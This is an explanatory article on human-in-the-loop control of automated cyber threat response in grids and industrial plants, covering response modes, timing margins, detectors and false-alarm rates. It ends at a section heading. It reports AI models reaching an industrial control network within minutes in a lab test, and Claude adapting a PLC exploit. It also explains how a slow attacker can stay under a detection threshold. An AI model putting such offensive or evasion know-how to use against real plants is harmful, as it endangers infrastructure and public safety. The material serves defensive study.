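# Human-in-the-loop control of automated threat response in power grids and industrial control systems

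## Control systems, their operators and the kinds of automated response

In human-in-the-loop control of automated threat response, software detects a suspected attack on a power grid, waterworks or factory and selects a countermeasure, while a person has some control over whether the countermeasure goes ahead. An intruder who reaches the controls can open breakers or overfill tanks, and software can act against an intrusion within seconds, often before anyone has read the alert. But detection software makes errors, and a countermeasure against a falsely detected attack can stop a turbine or black out a district.

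Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs one industrial process or grid, and it includes the controllers, the operator screens and the networks between them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in September 2023, is a common starting point for the subject. NIST is now revising it again, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on topics including anomaly detection, machine learning and AI.

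### From the sensor to the screen

A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system consists of a central server, long-distance links and field units. In a substation, where a grid changes voltage and switches lines in and out, an instrument transformer on an outgoing line scales the current down to something a small device can measure. A protective relay reads the scaled current and can open the line's breaker on its own when it measures a short circuit. A remote terminal unit (RTU), the substation's link to the outside world, collects readings from this and nearby relays. Many kilometres away, the central server polls the RTU at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), stores the values and displays them on the operator's screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI).

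A command follows the same path in reverse. The process operator, the person in the control room who runs the plant or grid, selects the breaker on the HMI and issues a command to open it. The server sends the command to the RTU, the RTU or relay energises the breaker's trip coil, the contacts part and the current drops to zero. The new breaker position comes back with the next poll, or sooner if the substation sends it as a priority alarm. Until then, the operator has no proof that the command worked.

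A water tank works a little differently, because most of the control is local. A pressure sensor at the bottom measures the depth. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers, compares the depth with its set points. It starts the pump below, say, 3 metres and stops it above 5. The PLC repeats this loop without waiting for an operator's command, and each cycle of such a loop can take anything from milliseconds to minutes. The operator changes the set points instead, for example by sending a new upper limit of 4.5 metres, which the PLC applies from then on.

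If the link to the control centre fails, the PLC will normally keep filling the tank using the last set points it received, but the operator can no longer see the level or change the limits. Engineers call these conditions loss of view and loss of control, and a badly chosen security response can cause both.

Engineers sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model of industrial networks. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

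| Purdue level | What sits there | Substation | Water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Instrument transformer, breaker | Level sensor, pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | Relay, RTU | PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, HMI | SCADA server, HMI |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian (a database of past readings) | Historian, maintenance planning |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, email | Office computers, billing |

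NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 can't connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. A buffer network, called the demilitarised zone, often separates the office and plant networks and lets them exchange data without a direct connection. Intruders often move down through these levels from the office network, using stolen passwords or a trusted remote-access path. Defenders can cut the connection at several points, but those links may also carry readings to the operator and commands to the equipment.

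### Who sees what

The operator's HMI shows levels, flows, breaker positions, trends and alarms. The operator can use it to start and stop equipment, change set points and, where the design allows, take a loop out of automatic control and run it by hand. An ordinary HMI does not show who has just logged in to the engineering workstation or which computer sent the last command to a PLC.

Security analysts examine alerts about possible intrusions, usually in a security operations centre and often off site. The alerts come from intrusion detection systems (IDS), which monitor traffic, devices or process readings for signs of attack, and from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on ordinary computers that detects malicious activity and can block it. With the right permissions, an analyst can disable an account, block an address or take a computer off the network. The analyst can't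 tell from the alert alone whether that computer is the only screen on which someone is monitoring a boiler.

For the draft NIST guide *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks on a small laboratory factory with a conveyor, a robot and a storage unit. In the first, an operator on rounds finds a hostile message on the supervisory HMI. The line is still running by itself, but the operator can no longer start or stop it from that screen and phones the cyber reporting hotline. An analyst then finds in the logs that someone plugged in a USB drive just before the message appeared. An engineer checks the historian and finds that the machinery did nothing unusual. It takes all three people to establish that the attack affected the HMI but not the process.

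In the second simulated attack, the analyst is the first to notice a problem. He or she sees unauthorised database traffic and calls the operator to ask whether production has suffered, which it hasn't. The analyst and engineer then find a large quantity of data leaving for an unknown address, but the team declares an incident only after the engineer has asked each database administrator whether the export was theirs. Because these exercises were scripted, with a response plan written and approved in advance, they are good evidence of which conversations a response needs but don't show how quickly people would have them in a real attack.

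Sometimes neither the security team nor the operator notices an attack. Koelemij (2026), in *Cyber Incident Strategy for the Process Industry*, points out that an attacker with valid credentials and ordinary engineering tools may do nothing the security team would notice, and may also freeze or replace the values on the operator's display. The first sign may then be something small, such as a valve that responds sluggishly or an alarm that doesn't fit the physical situation. Koelemij wants operators to escalate such oddities without waiting for a security alert, and wants security, operations, process safety and automation staff to examine them together. This takes a good deal of staff time, since most of the oddities will turn out to come from worn equipment or maintenance work.

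### Why an office response can stop a plant

The usual response to a suspicious office computer is to isolate it from the network, kill the offending program, reboot, or wipe the machine and reinstall it. These actions interrupt the user's work for an afternoon. Parsons argues in *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, written for the security training organisation SANS, that the same actions in a plant can halt production, damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

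If the suspicious computer is the water works' SCADA server, isolating it has the same effect as the failed link described above. The tank keeps operating, but the operator's screen stops updating. Isolating a whole network segment stops updates from everything in it, including any diagnostic signals that safety equipment sends to the control room.

Rebooting a controller interrupts the control loop. While a PLC restarts, it doesn't compare measurements with set points, and its outputs typically go to a preset state, which may stop pumps and close valves. This is probably harmless for a half-full water tank but may not be for a reactor that needs continuous cooling. Koelemij gives rebooting a controller in a narrow operating window as an example of a response that makes an incident worse. More generally, NIST notes that plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead and that even a moment's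 downtime may be unacceptable.

Killing a program is risky because it may be the HMI or the driver that communicates with the PLCs. NIST warns that antivirus software can also disturb time-critical control, and tells plants to identify which control application files the software should not scan during production. Age makes these problems worse, since control equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and may have little memory or processing power to spare for security software.

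Koelemij and Parsons argue from engineering experience, and neither counts how often a response has done such damage. But the mechanisms are hard to dispute, and neither writer concludes that defenders should do nothing. Koelemij judges a response by whether it lowers total risk, physical and digital together. Parsons similarly argues that containment does not always mean shutdown, and the two laboratory incidents give an example of a response with a shutdown and one without. After the attack on the HMI, the response plan authorised the operator to shut the unit down, which meant stopping the conveyor but leaving every computer on. After the data theft, the engineer blocked unneeded outbound traffic and disconnected the local historian. A copy of the historian in the cloud took over, and production never paused.

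Many substations and pumping stations, however, have no permanent staff, which is a reason for more automation in OT. NIST notes that such sites may need a built-in means of limiting the damage until somebody arrives, such as remote shutdown or disconnection.

### Approval, veto and automatic modes

An automated response is an action that software selects or carries out against a suspected intrusion. It can involve people in three ways, which differ in practice in what happens when nobody answers.

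In approval mode, the software proposes an action but does nothing until a person accepts it. In the laboratory factory of Powell and colleagues, when a monitoring tool detected a hostile connection to a PLC, it sent an alert to a dedicated security HMI, where the operator could either acknowledge the alert or press a button to isolate the network. The button made a security PLC signal a network device to cut the production cells off from outside connections. The process operator made the decision and was in a position to know what the machinery was doing at that moment. Office products have a similar mode. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade site, describes a response product that many customers are said to start in "human confirmation mode", where the software shows what it would do and a person confirms it.

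In veto mode, the software announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time. For example, the same security HMI could show a sixty-second countdown and a cancel button. If the operator has stepped out or is busy with a process alarm, the isolation goes ahead by default. This helps when the attack is real, but a false alarm can cause a nuisance or worse.

In automatic mode, the software acts at once and informs a person afterwards. *Nozomi unveils automated cyber defence for industrial networks* (Mitchell, 2025) describes one such product, Nozomi Arc, which runs on Windows, Mac and Linux machines in industrial networks. Its detection setting only monitors, its quarantine setting blocks a malicious file and keeps a copy, and its delete setting removes the file immediately. The choice between quarantine and deletion matters more in a plant than in an office because the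 "malicious" file may turn out to belong to the control software. Staff can restore a quarantined file, but they need a backup to replace a deleted one. Nozomi calls the product the first to automate threat response inside OT, and lets customers decide whether to turn on blocking.

A plant can also use different response modes for different actions, such as one for blocking a file and another for isolating a control room, and decide later which mode each action gets. Protective relays and safety instrumented systems (separate sensors, logic and valves that shut a process down when it leaves safe limits) also act without human approval, but they respond to the state of the physical process and do not detect intruders.

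"Human in the loop" normally means approval mode, since the system can't act without a person's approval. "Human on the loop" means veto mode, where a person supervises and can intervene. Automatic mode leaves the person out of the loop, although people also use "on the loop" loosely for this mode when someone is watching and can reverse the action afterwards.

In practice, the term is used more loosely. NIST applies "human in the loop" to simple monitoring systems, in which a sensor reports that a door is open and a guard goes to look. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Yet they also use the phrase for "intervention points" in control logic that otherwise updates itself, which seems closer to veto mode. A buyer therefore learns little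 from a supplier's promise of a human in the loop without knowing what the software does when the human doesn't reply.

### From detection to recovery

A response to an intrusion has six stages: detect, check, decide, act, physical effect and recover. At the water works, for example, an IDS might detect that an unfamiliar computer is sending commands to the pump's PLC. The analyst checks whether a contractor has work scheduled and phones the operator to ask how the tank is behaving. The three modes differ mainly in how the decision to cut the connection is made. In approval mode the software waits for a person to decide, in veto mode it waits for a deadline, and in automatic mode it has already decided, probably before the phone call. The action is a firewall rule that takes effect almost immediately.

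The physical effect may take longer to appear. The operator notices nothing if the rule blocks only the intruder. If the rule also blocks the SCADA server, the level on the screen stops updating, and someone may have to drive out and read the gauge. Meanwhile, the real level keeps changing, possibly under set points that the intruder altered before the connection closed.

Staff begin recovery by working out what they can still trust. In the first laboratory incident, the team replaced the compromised HMI with a spare, loaded its program from a protected backup, and restarted the line while the plant was still disconnected from the business network. Operators, engineers, maintenance staff and analysts watched the line run before the operator plugged the outside connection back in.

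## How much time a response has

Every stage between detection and physical effect takes time, and all the stages share one allowance. A response to an attack on a running process works only if

*detection + checking + decision + execution + equipment movement < recovery margin*

The recovery margin is the time and physical slack left for operators or software to bring the process back to safety. Execution means sending the command through the network to the controller. Equipment movement is the physical response that follows, such as a valve closing or a motor running down.

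Some of these terms cannot be shortened during an attack. A motorised valve, for example, closes only as fast as its motor and the pipework allow. It therefore makes sense to subtract the equipment's time first, then the network's, to see how much remains for detection software and people. The network's share can be larger than it looks because of polling. If a server polls its field units every 5 seconds, one of NIST's example intervals, a reading may be nearly 5 seconds old before it reaches the operator's screen.

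### Process safety time

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system acting correctly when needed. Engineers in this field had to solve a version of this problem long before they worried about intruders. They start from process safety time, the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial plant users, takes this definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for process industries such as chemicals and oil refining, has nearly the same wording.

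*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) divides the response time of a safety instrumented system into the time taken by the sensor, the logic that interprets it and the "final element", often a valve. The total must be less than the process safety time minus an allowance for a small error in the trip setting. A security response must also fit checking and a decision into that time, and both are usually slower than any of the other three steps.

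Designers have to do this sum for the worst case. In a controller manual (ManualsLib, *Configuring the safety program*), Siemens tells engineers always to assume the maximum response time and keep it below the process safety time. Engineers can measure the longest time a valve takes to close, but there is no limit on how long a person might take to answer an approval request, because they may be driving or on another call. A plant that uses approval mode therefore can't state a maximum response time unless the software has a default for when nobody answers. A plant that uses veto mode can, because the countdown has a fixed length.

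The time available also depends on when the clock starts. Dearden counts from when the safety system trips, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to establish. This is a particular problem with attacks, because an intruder who shifts a process gradually, always within permitted limits, leaves no obvious moment of failure. A speaker on Kenexis's functional safety podcast calls the standard definition "only partially helpful" for deciding how fast equipment must respond, and describes a new term, maximum equipment response time, meant to suit this purpose better.

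PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining industry magazine, divides the available time more usefully into two periods. The first, time to trip, runs from the initial failure until the process reaches the safety system's trip point. The second runs from the trip point to the limit of what the equipment can stand, and the safety system has to act within it. A security response therefore has two deadlines, the trip point and the equipment's limit. If it succeeds before the trip point, the plant keeps running. After that, the safety system should still prevent an accident, but only by shutting the process down, which may be enough to achieve the attacker's goal.

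### A tank with 3.7 seconds to spare

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, describe a water treatment testbed in which one tank leaves very little time to respond. The tank is full at 100 units. The level normally sits at 80, the PLC starts to correct it at 82, and the operator's alarm sounds at 90. In their scenario, an intruder makes the level rise unusually fast, by about 1.5 units a second. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close.

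The water level has to rise 10 units between the alarm and an overflow, which takes about 6.7 seconds at 1.5 units per second. The valve takes 3 seconds to shut. Assuming water enters at the full rate until then, that leaves about 3.7 seconds for the alarm to reach someone, for that person to check it and decide what to do, and for the command to reach the valve. With 5-second polling, the time could run out before the alarm appears on the screen.

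In the simulated attack, software carried out the recovery without needing human approval. But alarms and responses run in discrete control cycles, and the tank level had reached 96 by the time recovery began. It rose another 4.5 units while the valve closed, and the tank overflowed. If the valve had started to close at 95.5, a third of a second earlier, the tank would just about have held.

The valve may not keep its 3-second closing time, either. Dearden warns that valves stick and sensors respond more slowly as deposits build up on them. Engineers often allow for this by requiring the safety response to take less than half the process safety time. Dearden finds this rule of thumb somewhat arbitrary, and calculates that over ten years it is equivalent to assuming the response slows by about 7% a year, compounded. At that rate, the tank's valve would take about 6 seconds to close after ten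 years, and the 3.7 seconds left for everything else would shrink to 0.7. At 2% a year, Dearden's suggested figure for valves that handle clean fluids, about 3 seconds would remain. Dearden proposes these percentages only because nothing better is available, so a plant would benefit from timing its own valves.

### Attacks that defenders detect too late

The tank is one of many cases in the same study. Abbas and colleagues wanted to know how often an attack could use up the recovery margin before anyone detected it. When that happens, the detector works and the prescribed recovery starts, but the recovery still fails. They call such a weakness "too late to recover". The recovery may be infeasible, because it can't finish in time, or unsafe, because it pushes some other part of the plant past its limits.

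They built a program, also called RISK, to look for these cases. It uses a plant's PLC code, alarm rules, recovery procedures and logs of normal operation. From the logs it calculates the smallest slack the process had before reaching a limit, the shortest time it would have taken to use up its slack at its current speed, and the fastest rate at which recovery restored the slack. For the water tank after an ordinary alarm, these were about 5 units, 6 seconds and 2 units a second, so there was little to spare even without an attacker.

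A language model, GPT-4, then proposes manipulations that might exhaust the margin. A software copy of the PLC runs each one, and a fixed algorithm, not the model, checks whether the plant reached its recovery target in time and without breaking another limit. Abbas and colleagues then repeated the validated cases on testbeds with real PLCs. The hypothetical attacker works remotely, stays within the configured operating limits, and can't change the control logic, the alarms or the safety systems. The attacker also loses all access at the moment of detection, an assumption that favors the defenders.

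The three testbeds were a miniature factory with robots, a chemical plant and a water treatment plant. The last two combined real PLCs with simulated physical processes.

| Testbed | Scenarios | Unrecoverable | Median margin at detection (range) | Unrecoverable after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 188 | 137 (73%) | 5 s (1–12 s) | 38 |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 (77%) | 18 s (1–45 s) | 39 |
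| Water treatment | 158 | 123 (78%) | 7 s (4–16 s) | 34 |
| All | 517 | 392 (76%) | | 111 |

The margins in the table are the time left at detection in the unrecoverable scenarios. None was longer than 45 seconds, so the 60-second veto countdown imagined in the previous section would have outlasted all of them.

Of the 392 unrecoverable scenarios, 222 were infeasible. In one, a loaded crane is moving at 0.42 metres a second when the system detects the attack, and a shelf is 35 millimetres away. The crane travels 21 millimetres during the reaction delay and needs another 22 to brake, so it hits the shelf. At that speed, 21 millimetres takes a twentieth of a second. If a person took one second to react, the crane would travel 420 millimetres before it began to brake. An emergency stop isn't always safe either. In another scenario, two robots are about to collide at a kiln, and stopping one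 abruptly could make it drop the workpiece it is carrying.

The other 170 were unsafe. In one, the pressure in a reactor is too high and the procedure is to open a relief vent fully. This sends about 18 kilograms of gas a second into a flare header, the pipe that carries waste gas away for burning. The header is designed for 15 kilograms a second and exceeds its pressure limit after about 12 seconds, but the reactor needs about 40 seconds to reach its target pressure. Faster approval would not help, because the approved action causes the damage. An experienced operator might open the vent only partway, if a smaller flow would be enough to save the reactor, but would have to think of this within seconds.

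Abbas and colleagues got the figure of 76% by deliberately searching for unrecoverable scenarios, using documents that a plant owner has and an intruder may not, so it doesn't estimate how often real attacks would be unrecoverable. When they gave the language model the same goal but took away the model of the plant and the patterns from its logs, the share fell to 14%. Two earlier attack-generation tools, which don't look for unrecoverable states, produced them in 7% and 8% of their scenarios under the same rules. Those aren't rates for real attacks either, but they suggest how much the result depends on the search.

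The three testbeds also had no independent safety instrumented system, so "unrecoverable" means that the prescribed recovery failed, and a real plant might still have shut down safely. Software started each recovery automatically, so the results include no human delay. More scenarios would presumably fail if people had to approve the recovery.

However, the study did not model human improvisation, which might have saved some. Abbas and colleagues doubt that improvisation would help much once the margin is nearly gone, because valves and motors still take time to move. Their argument is convincing when 5 seconds remain, but less so when there are 45.

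Abbas and colleagues replayed the 392 scenarios with each of two published detectors and found that, in most of them, the plant could no longer recover by the time the detector could make a difference. SAIN, which checks readings against rules that should always hold in a given operating state, caught 111 of the attacks (28%) while the plant could still recover. A detector based on a physical model of the process caught 77 (20%) in time.

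Changes to the plant itself helped much more than the better detector, SAIN. The researchers set alarms to trigger earlier within the permitted operating range, limited how fast equipment could change its output, and added intermediate recovery steps. They chose these changes from general safety principles, without tailoring them to the attacks. The changes made 281 of the 392 unrecoverable scenarios recoverable, compared with the 111 that SAIN blocked. Earlier alarms can also cause more false ones, a drawback that Abbas and colleagues acknowledge but don't measure.

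They also applied the program, in offline simulation, to the steam boiler of a commercial fertilizer plant, using its control code, operator guidance and 12 days of logs. They found a scenario in which an intruder lowers the water level in the boiler's steam drum without leaving the permitted operating range. The alarm then goes off, the intruder loses access, and the recovery system immediately reduces the burner's firing rate and admits more water. The level still falls to the emergency threshold, and the boiler's protection system shuts the unit down. The response is too late to keep the plant running, but the shutdown happens in time to prevent an accident.

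The plant's engineers confirmed that the problem was relevant to their operations. They revised their guidance so that operators intervene earlier and check that valves respond, changed how they tune the controllers, and began periodically inspecting and calibrating the equipment that recovery depends on. This is the study's best evidence that the problem exists outside laboratories, although it concerns one boiler and a simulated attack.

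### Ninety seconds on the Iberian grid

The fastest responses on a power grid happen too quickly for a person to take part. A protective relay and its breaker typically clear a short circuit on a transmission line in about a tenth of a second. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls below a set threshold, usually acts within a second.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, which was not an attack, is a well-documented example of how quickly a whole grid can fail. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage but does no useful work), and generators that rapidly reduced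 output or disconnected.

According to the trade site Digital Substation, the first generators tripped at 12:32 and the cascade then took about 90 seconds. Spain and Portugal lost their entire national loads, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Ninety seconds is too short for redispatch, in which control room staff order power stations to raise or lower their output. Staff have to choose and contact the stations, and the generators then need time to adjust, so redispatch normally takes minutes at least. An analyst who received an intrusion alert when the first generator tripped would have had little chance to check it before the blackout, let alone phone a grid operator and get approval for a countermeasure.

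But Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage in Spain had become more variable much earlier, from about 09:00, with no significant swings until shortly after 10:30. From those first swings, people had about two hours in which they could in principle have acted, but they would have had to recognise the danger. Renewable generation was following its usual pattern, and the panel described a typical spring day in south-western Spain. As with the boiler, most of the available time passed before anything looked like an emergency.

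An attack could be faster or slower than this accident, depending on where it began and how heavily loaded the grid was, so the blackout doesn't provide a standard deadline for grid operators. It does show that a ten-minute approval procedure can be adequate at 11:00 but too slow to help at 12:33.

### Where people have time

Other processes are much slower. The time available is roughly the physical slack divided by the rate at which the process uses it up, so a large store with a small net flow gives people plenty of time. The tank in the water treatment testbed would allow ten minutes between the alarm and the last moment to start closing the valve if its level rose by only about one unit a minute, 90 times more slowly than in the attack. Full-sized reservoirs can easily fill more slowly than that. A reservoir with room for another 5,000 cubic metres and a net inflow of 500 cubic metres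 an hour takes ten hours to overflow, so an operator could send someone to look at it before approving a response.

Heat networks pipe hot water from a central plant to buildings. The water and the buildings store heat, so if an attacker turns off a boiler, homes usually take hours to become uncomfortably cold. A short wait for human approval therefore does little harm, and a false trip may do more.

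A plant has to work out how much time it has for each physical quantity and each action separately, because some leave far less time than others at the same site. The pressure in a heat network can change within seconds if a pump stops or a valve closes too quickly, even though the temperature hardly moves. In one chemical dosing scenario on the water treatment testbed, about 45 litres of under-treated water had already passed the dosing point when the system detected the attack. That water needed about 18 seconds to reach the next treatment stage, and the corrected dose needed about 25. A waterworks might therefore have no time to correct the water already in that pipe, even if it has hours to respond to a change in its reservoir.

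Delays inside the equipment can leave less time to respond than a process's temperature or level suggests. In a chemical plant scenario, the reactor was at 148 °C at detection, 2 degrees below its limit, and was warming by half a degree a second, which left 4 seconds. The coolant valve took 2.7 seconds to open, because a limiter slows it down to protect the pipes from pressure surges, and the coolant then needed time to carry the heat away. Even if the cooling had worked as soon as the valve opened, an operator would have had only 1.3 seconds to respond.

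### The time before an attacker reaches the process

All these margins apply once an attacker can manipulate the process. Defenders have more time if they detect the intrusion while the attacker is still moving through the office or buffer network towards the plant. Responses there, such as disabling an office account, are also less likely to disturb the machinery.

AI may be shortening this earlier period. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes how Booz Allen, a US consulting and technology firm, tested AI models in an isolated OT laboratory on industrial systems that were unfamiliar to them. The models met every objective in all eight scenarios, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, starting from a compromise at the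 network's perimeter.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. It sells cyber defence products, and according to ExecutiveBiz, a site that covers US government contractors, it introduced a new one, Vellox Labs Guile, alongside the report. The product plants false signals in a network to lead an attacker's AI towards decoys. The firm also called for enforceable deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to show that they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. It therefore had a reason to pick scenarios that sound demanding but that its models could win, though this doesn't make the measurement wrong. A perfect score also doesn't show which defences would have stopped the models. The 16 minutes are best read as proof that such speed is possible in a laboratory, and a plant with stricter separation between its networks might hold out for longer.

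The firm's research suggests that this could still be too fast for some approval procedures. In Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first EDR alert to an incident commander's approval, while the automated attacker took six minutes to take over the whole domain, the system that manages a network's accounts and computers. That research served another Booz Allen product, Vellox Striker, which simulates AI-powered attackers. The test also differed from the one in the OT laboratory, so the difference between their times means little. Still, a defender with 16 minutes has time to phone a control room to check an alert, but not to wait 45 minutes for a signature.

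AI worked more slowly in another experiment. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of PLC to another from the same manufacturer, WAGO. The work took hours and left the controller unusable. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because moving through a network and developing an attack on a particular device are different tasks. The extra hours don't necessarily help a defender, because an attacker who can buy the same controller can do that work, and ruin a few devices in the process, before attacking the plant.

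## How intrusions are detected and how often the detectors are wrong

Defenders can start responding only after something raises an alert. Intrusion detection systems differ in where they collect data and in what they compare it with. Network systems watch traffic at a few chosen points, often near firewalls, while host systems run on one device and monitor activity such as file access. *SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 works that combine detectors with maps of possible attack paths. It recommends using both kinds of detector, because network systems cover more ground and host systems give more detail.

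### Signatures, protocol rules and learned models

A signature is a stored pattern from a known attack, such as a sequence of malware code. The detector compares each file or message with its database of signatures and raises an alert on a match. *Explainable SCADA Hybrid IDS* (Skrodelis, Romānovs and Liekniņš, 2025) describes signatures as precise against known threats but weak against new ones. Koelemij's intruder with valid credentials may not match any signature.

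Control traffic is repetitive enough that a plant can list the commands it permits. At the water works, the rules might let the SCADA server read values from the PLC and change its set points, let the engineering workstation load new control logic during announced work, and raise an alert for any other command. Writing these rules doesn't require examples of past attacks. But a permitted command can still be harmful. A new upper limit for the tank passes the check whether the operator or an intruder typed it, unless another rule restricts the value.

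Detection rules can be more specific in digital substations, where relays report breaker positions and trip signals in GOOSE messages. These messages have no built-in encryption or authentication and must arrive within about 4 milliseconds. Moore (2026) explains in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* that each message carries a state number, which increases when the reported value changes, and a sequence number, which increases when the relay repeats a message. By comparing both numbers with the arrival times, a monitor can usually detect an old message that someone has sent again.

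Learned models replace these handwritten rules with statistics from recorded traffic. Some are trained on labelled examples of attacks, and others only on normal traffic. The second kind typically compresses and reconstructs each message, and treats a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. Moore compared the two approaches on simulated substation traffic using F1, a score that combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of attack data the detector flags (1 is perfect). A random forest, which is a set of decision trees, scored 0.95 after training on labelled attacks but took 21.8 milliseconds per message. The best normal-only model scored 0.87 and took 1.1 milliseconds. Moore notes that the software library probably exaggerates the random forest's time. The 4-millisecond limit matters mainly for detectors that must block a message before it arrives, and much less for those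 that alert a person.

### Comparing sensor readings with physics

Another kind of detector ignores the traffic and asks whether the readings are physically plausible. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, built one called GeCo, which fits simple equations to a plant's past data. For a tank at SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a six-stage testbed in Singapore, GeCo arrived at

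*next level = current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009*

An engineer would write roughly the same equation, with the two factors converting flow into millimetres of water. If the reported level rises faster than the flows can explain, something is wrong with a sensor, a pipe or the data. Writing such equations by hand is hard. Wolsing and colleagues mention a group of experts from Singapore's water utility who spent months on a model of SWaT without success.

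No prediction is exact, so the detector needs a way to tell a real deviation from noise. GeCo uses the cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM. At each reading it takes the size of the prediction error, subtracts a fixed allowance for normal error, and adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

*new sum = max(0, old sum + error − allowance)*

The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold. Here is the test applied to ten invented readings, taken one per second, with an allowance of 0.5 mm. A pump starts at reading 3 and briefly disturbs the water. An attacker begins falsifying the level at reading 6.

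| Reading | Error (mm) | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 (pump starts) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 (attack starts) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

A threshold of 1 catches the attack at its first false reading, but it gives a false alarm when the pump starts. A threshold of 1.5 avoids the false alarm but delays detection by one second. A threshold of 3.2 would avoid false alarms even if the pump disturbed the readings much more, but it delays the alarm until reading 10, four seconds after the attack began. That is longer than the 3.7 seconds the fast-filling tank in the previous section had to spare.

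The sum detects the attack because the attack's errors persist. Checking each error separately would not have worked here, because the largest error came from the pump. However, an error that always stays below the allowance never adds to the sum, so an attacker patient enough to stay below it can escape the test.

GeCo sets the allowance at the average error during normal operation plus one standard deviation. Its threshold is the largest sum in normal data multiplied by a safety factor. Wolsing and colleagues suggest starting with a factor of about 1.5. With the peak of 1.2 in the table, that gives a threshold of 1.8 and an alarm at reading 8.

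### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a network carries one million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. Only about 1% of the alerts are real, although the detector classifies about 99.9% of events correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of events that are malicious, is so low.

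A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms if it is independent, meaning that a false alarm from the first doesn't make one from the second more likely. The table shows the effect of alerting someone only when both detectors agree.

| Condition for an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Both, second equally good and independent | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
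| Both, second weaker (90% detection, 5% false alarms) but independent | 8.9 | 50 | 15% |
| Both, but second repeats half the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

A mediocre second signal with independent errors helps more than a good one that makes the same mistakes as the first. A traffic detector and a physical check on the tank make fairly independent errors on an ordinary day, but not during maintenance, when a contractor's laptop can trigger the traffic detector while the contractor's work on the pump disturbs the water level. Waiting for a change in the water level to confirm a network alert also leaves less margin for recovery, and an attack that hasn't yet affected the process won't change the level.

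Dehlaghi-Ghadim, Ericsson and colleagues, in *Using Decision Support to Fortify Industrial Control System against Cyberattacks*, encountered the base-rate problem on a simulated bottling plant. Their model classified traffic summaries with 98.1% accuracy, which they considered too low for intrusion detection. Each network link produced a summary every half second, or 172,800 a day, so a 1.9% error rate would mean about 3,300 mistakes per link per day. They therefore had the system confirm an attack only if a majority of the summaries in a 5-second window pointed to one. This filters out isolated mistakes, but the votes all come from the same model looking at the same link, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the second. The system could recommend a response after a total delay of 2 to 6 seconds.

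The number of false alarms also depends on how often a detector makes a decision, so an advertised false-alarm rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) uses the same 0.1% false-alarm rate for detectors that judge a plant's readings every 30 seconds. Each detector makes 2,880 decisions a day and raises about three false alarms, which a control room might tolerate.

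Alerts can also be checked against the network's known weaknesses, and Agiollo and colleagues review methods that discard an alert if it does not lie on a plausible path through those weaknesses. But Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, regard combining alerts from several detectors sensibly as an unsolved problem. Requiring the detectors to agree misses attacks that only one of them can detect, while accepting an alert from any of them adds together all their false alarms.

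### Results on public testbeds

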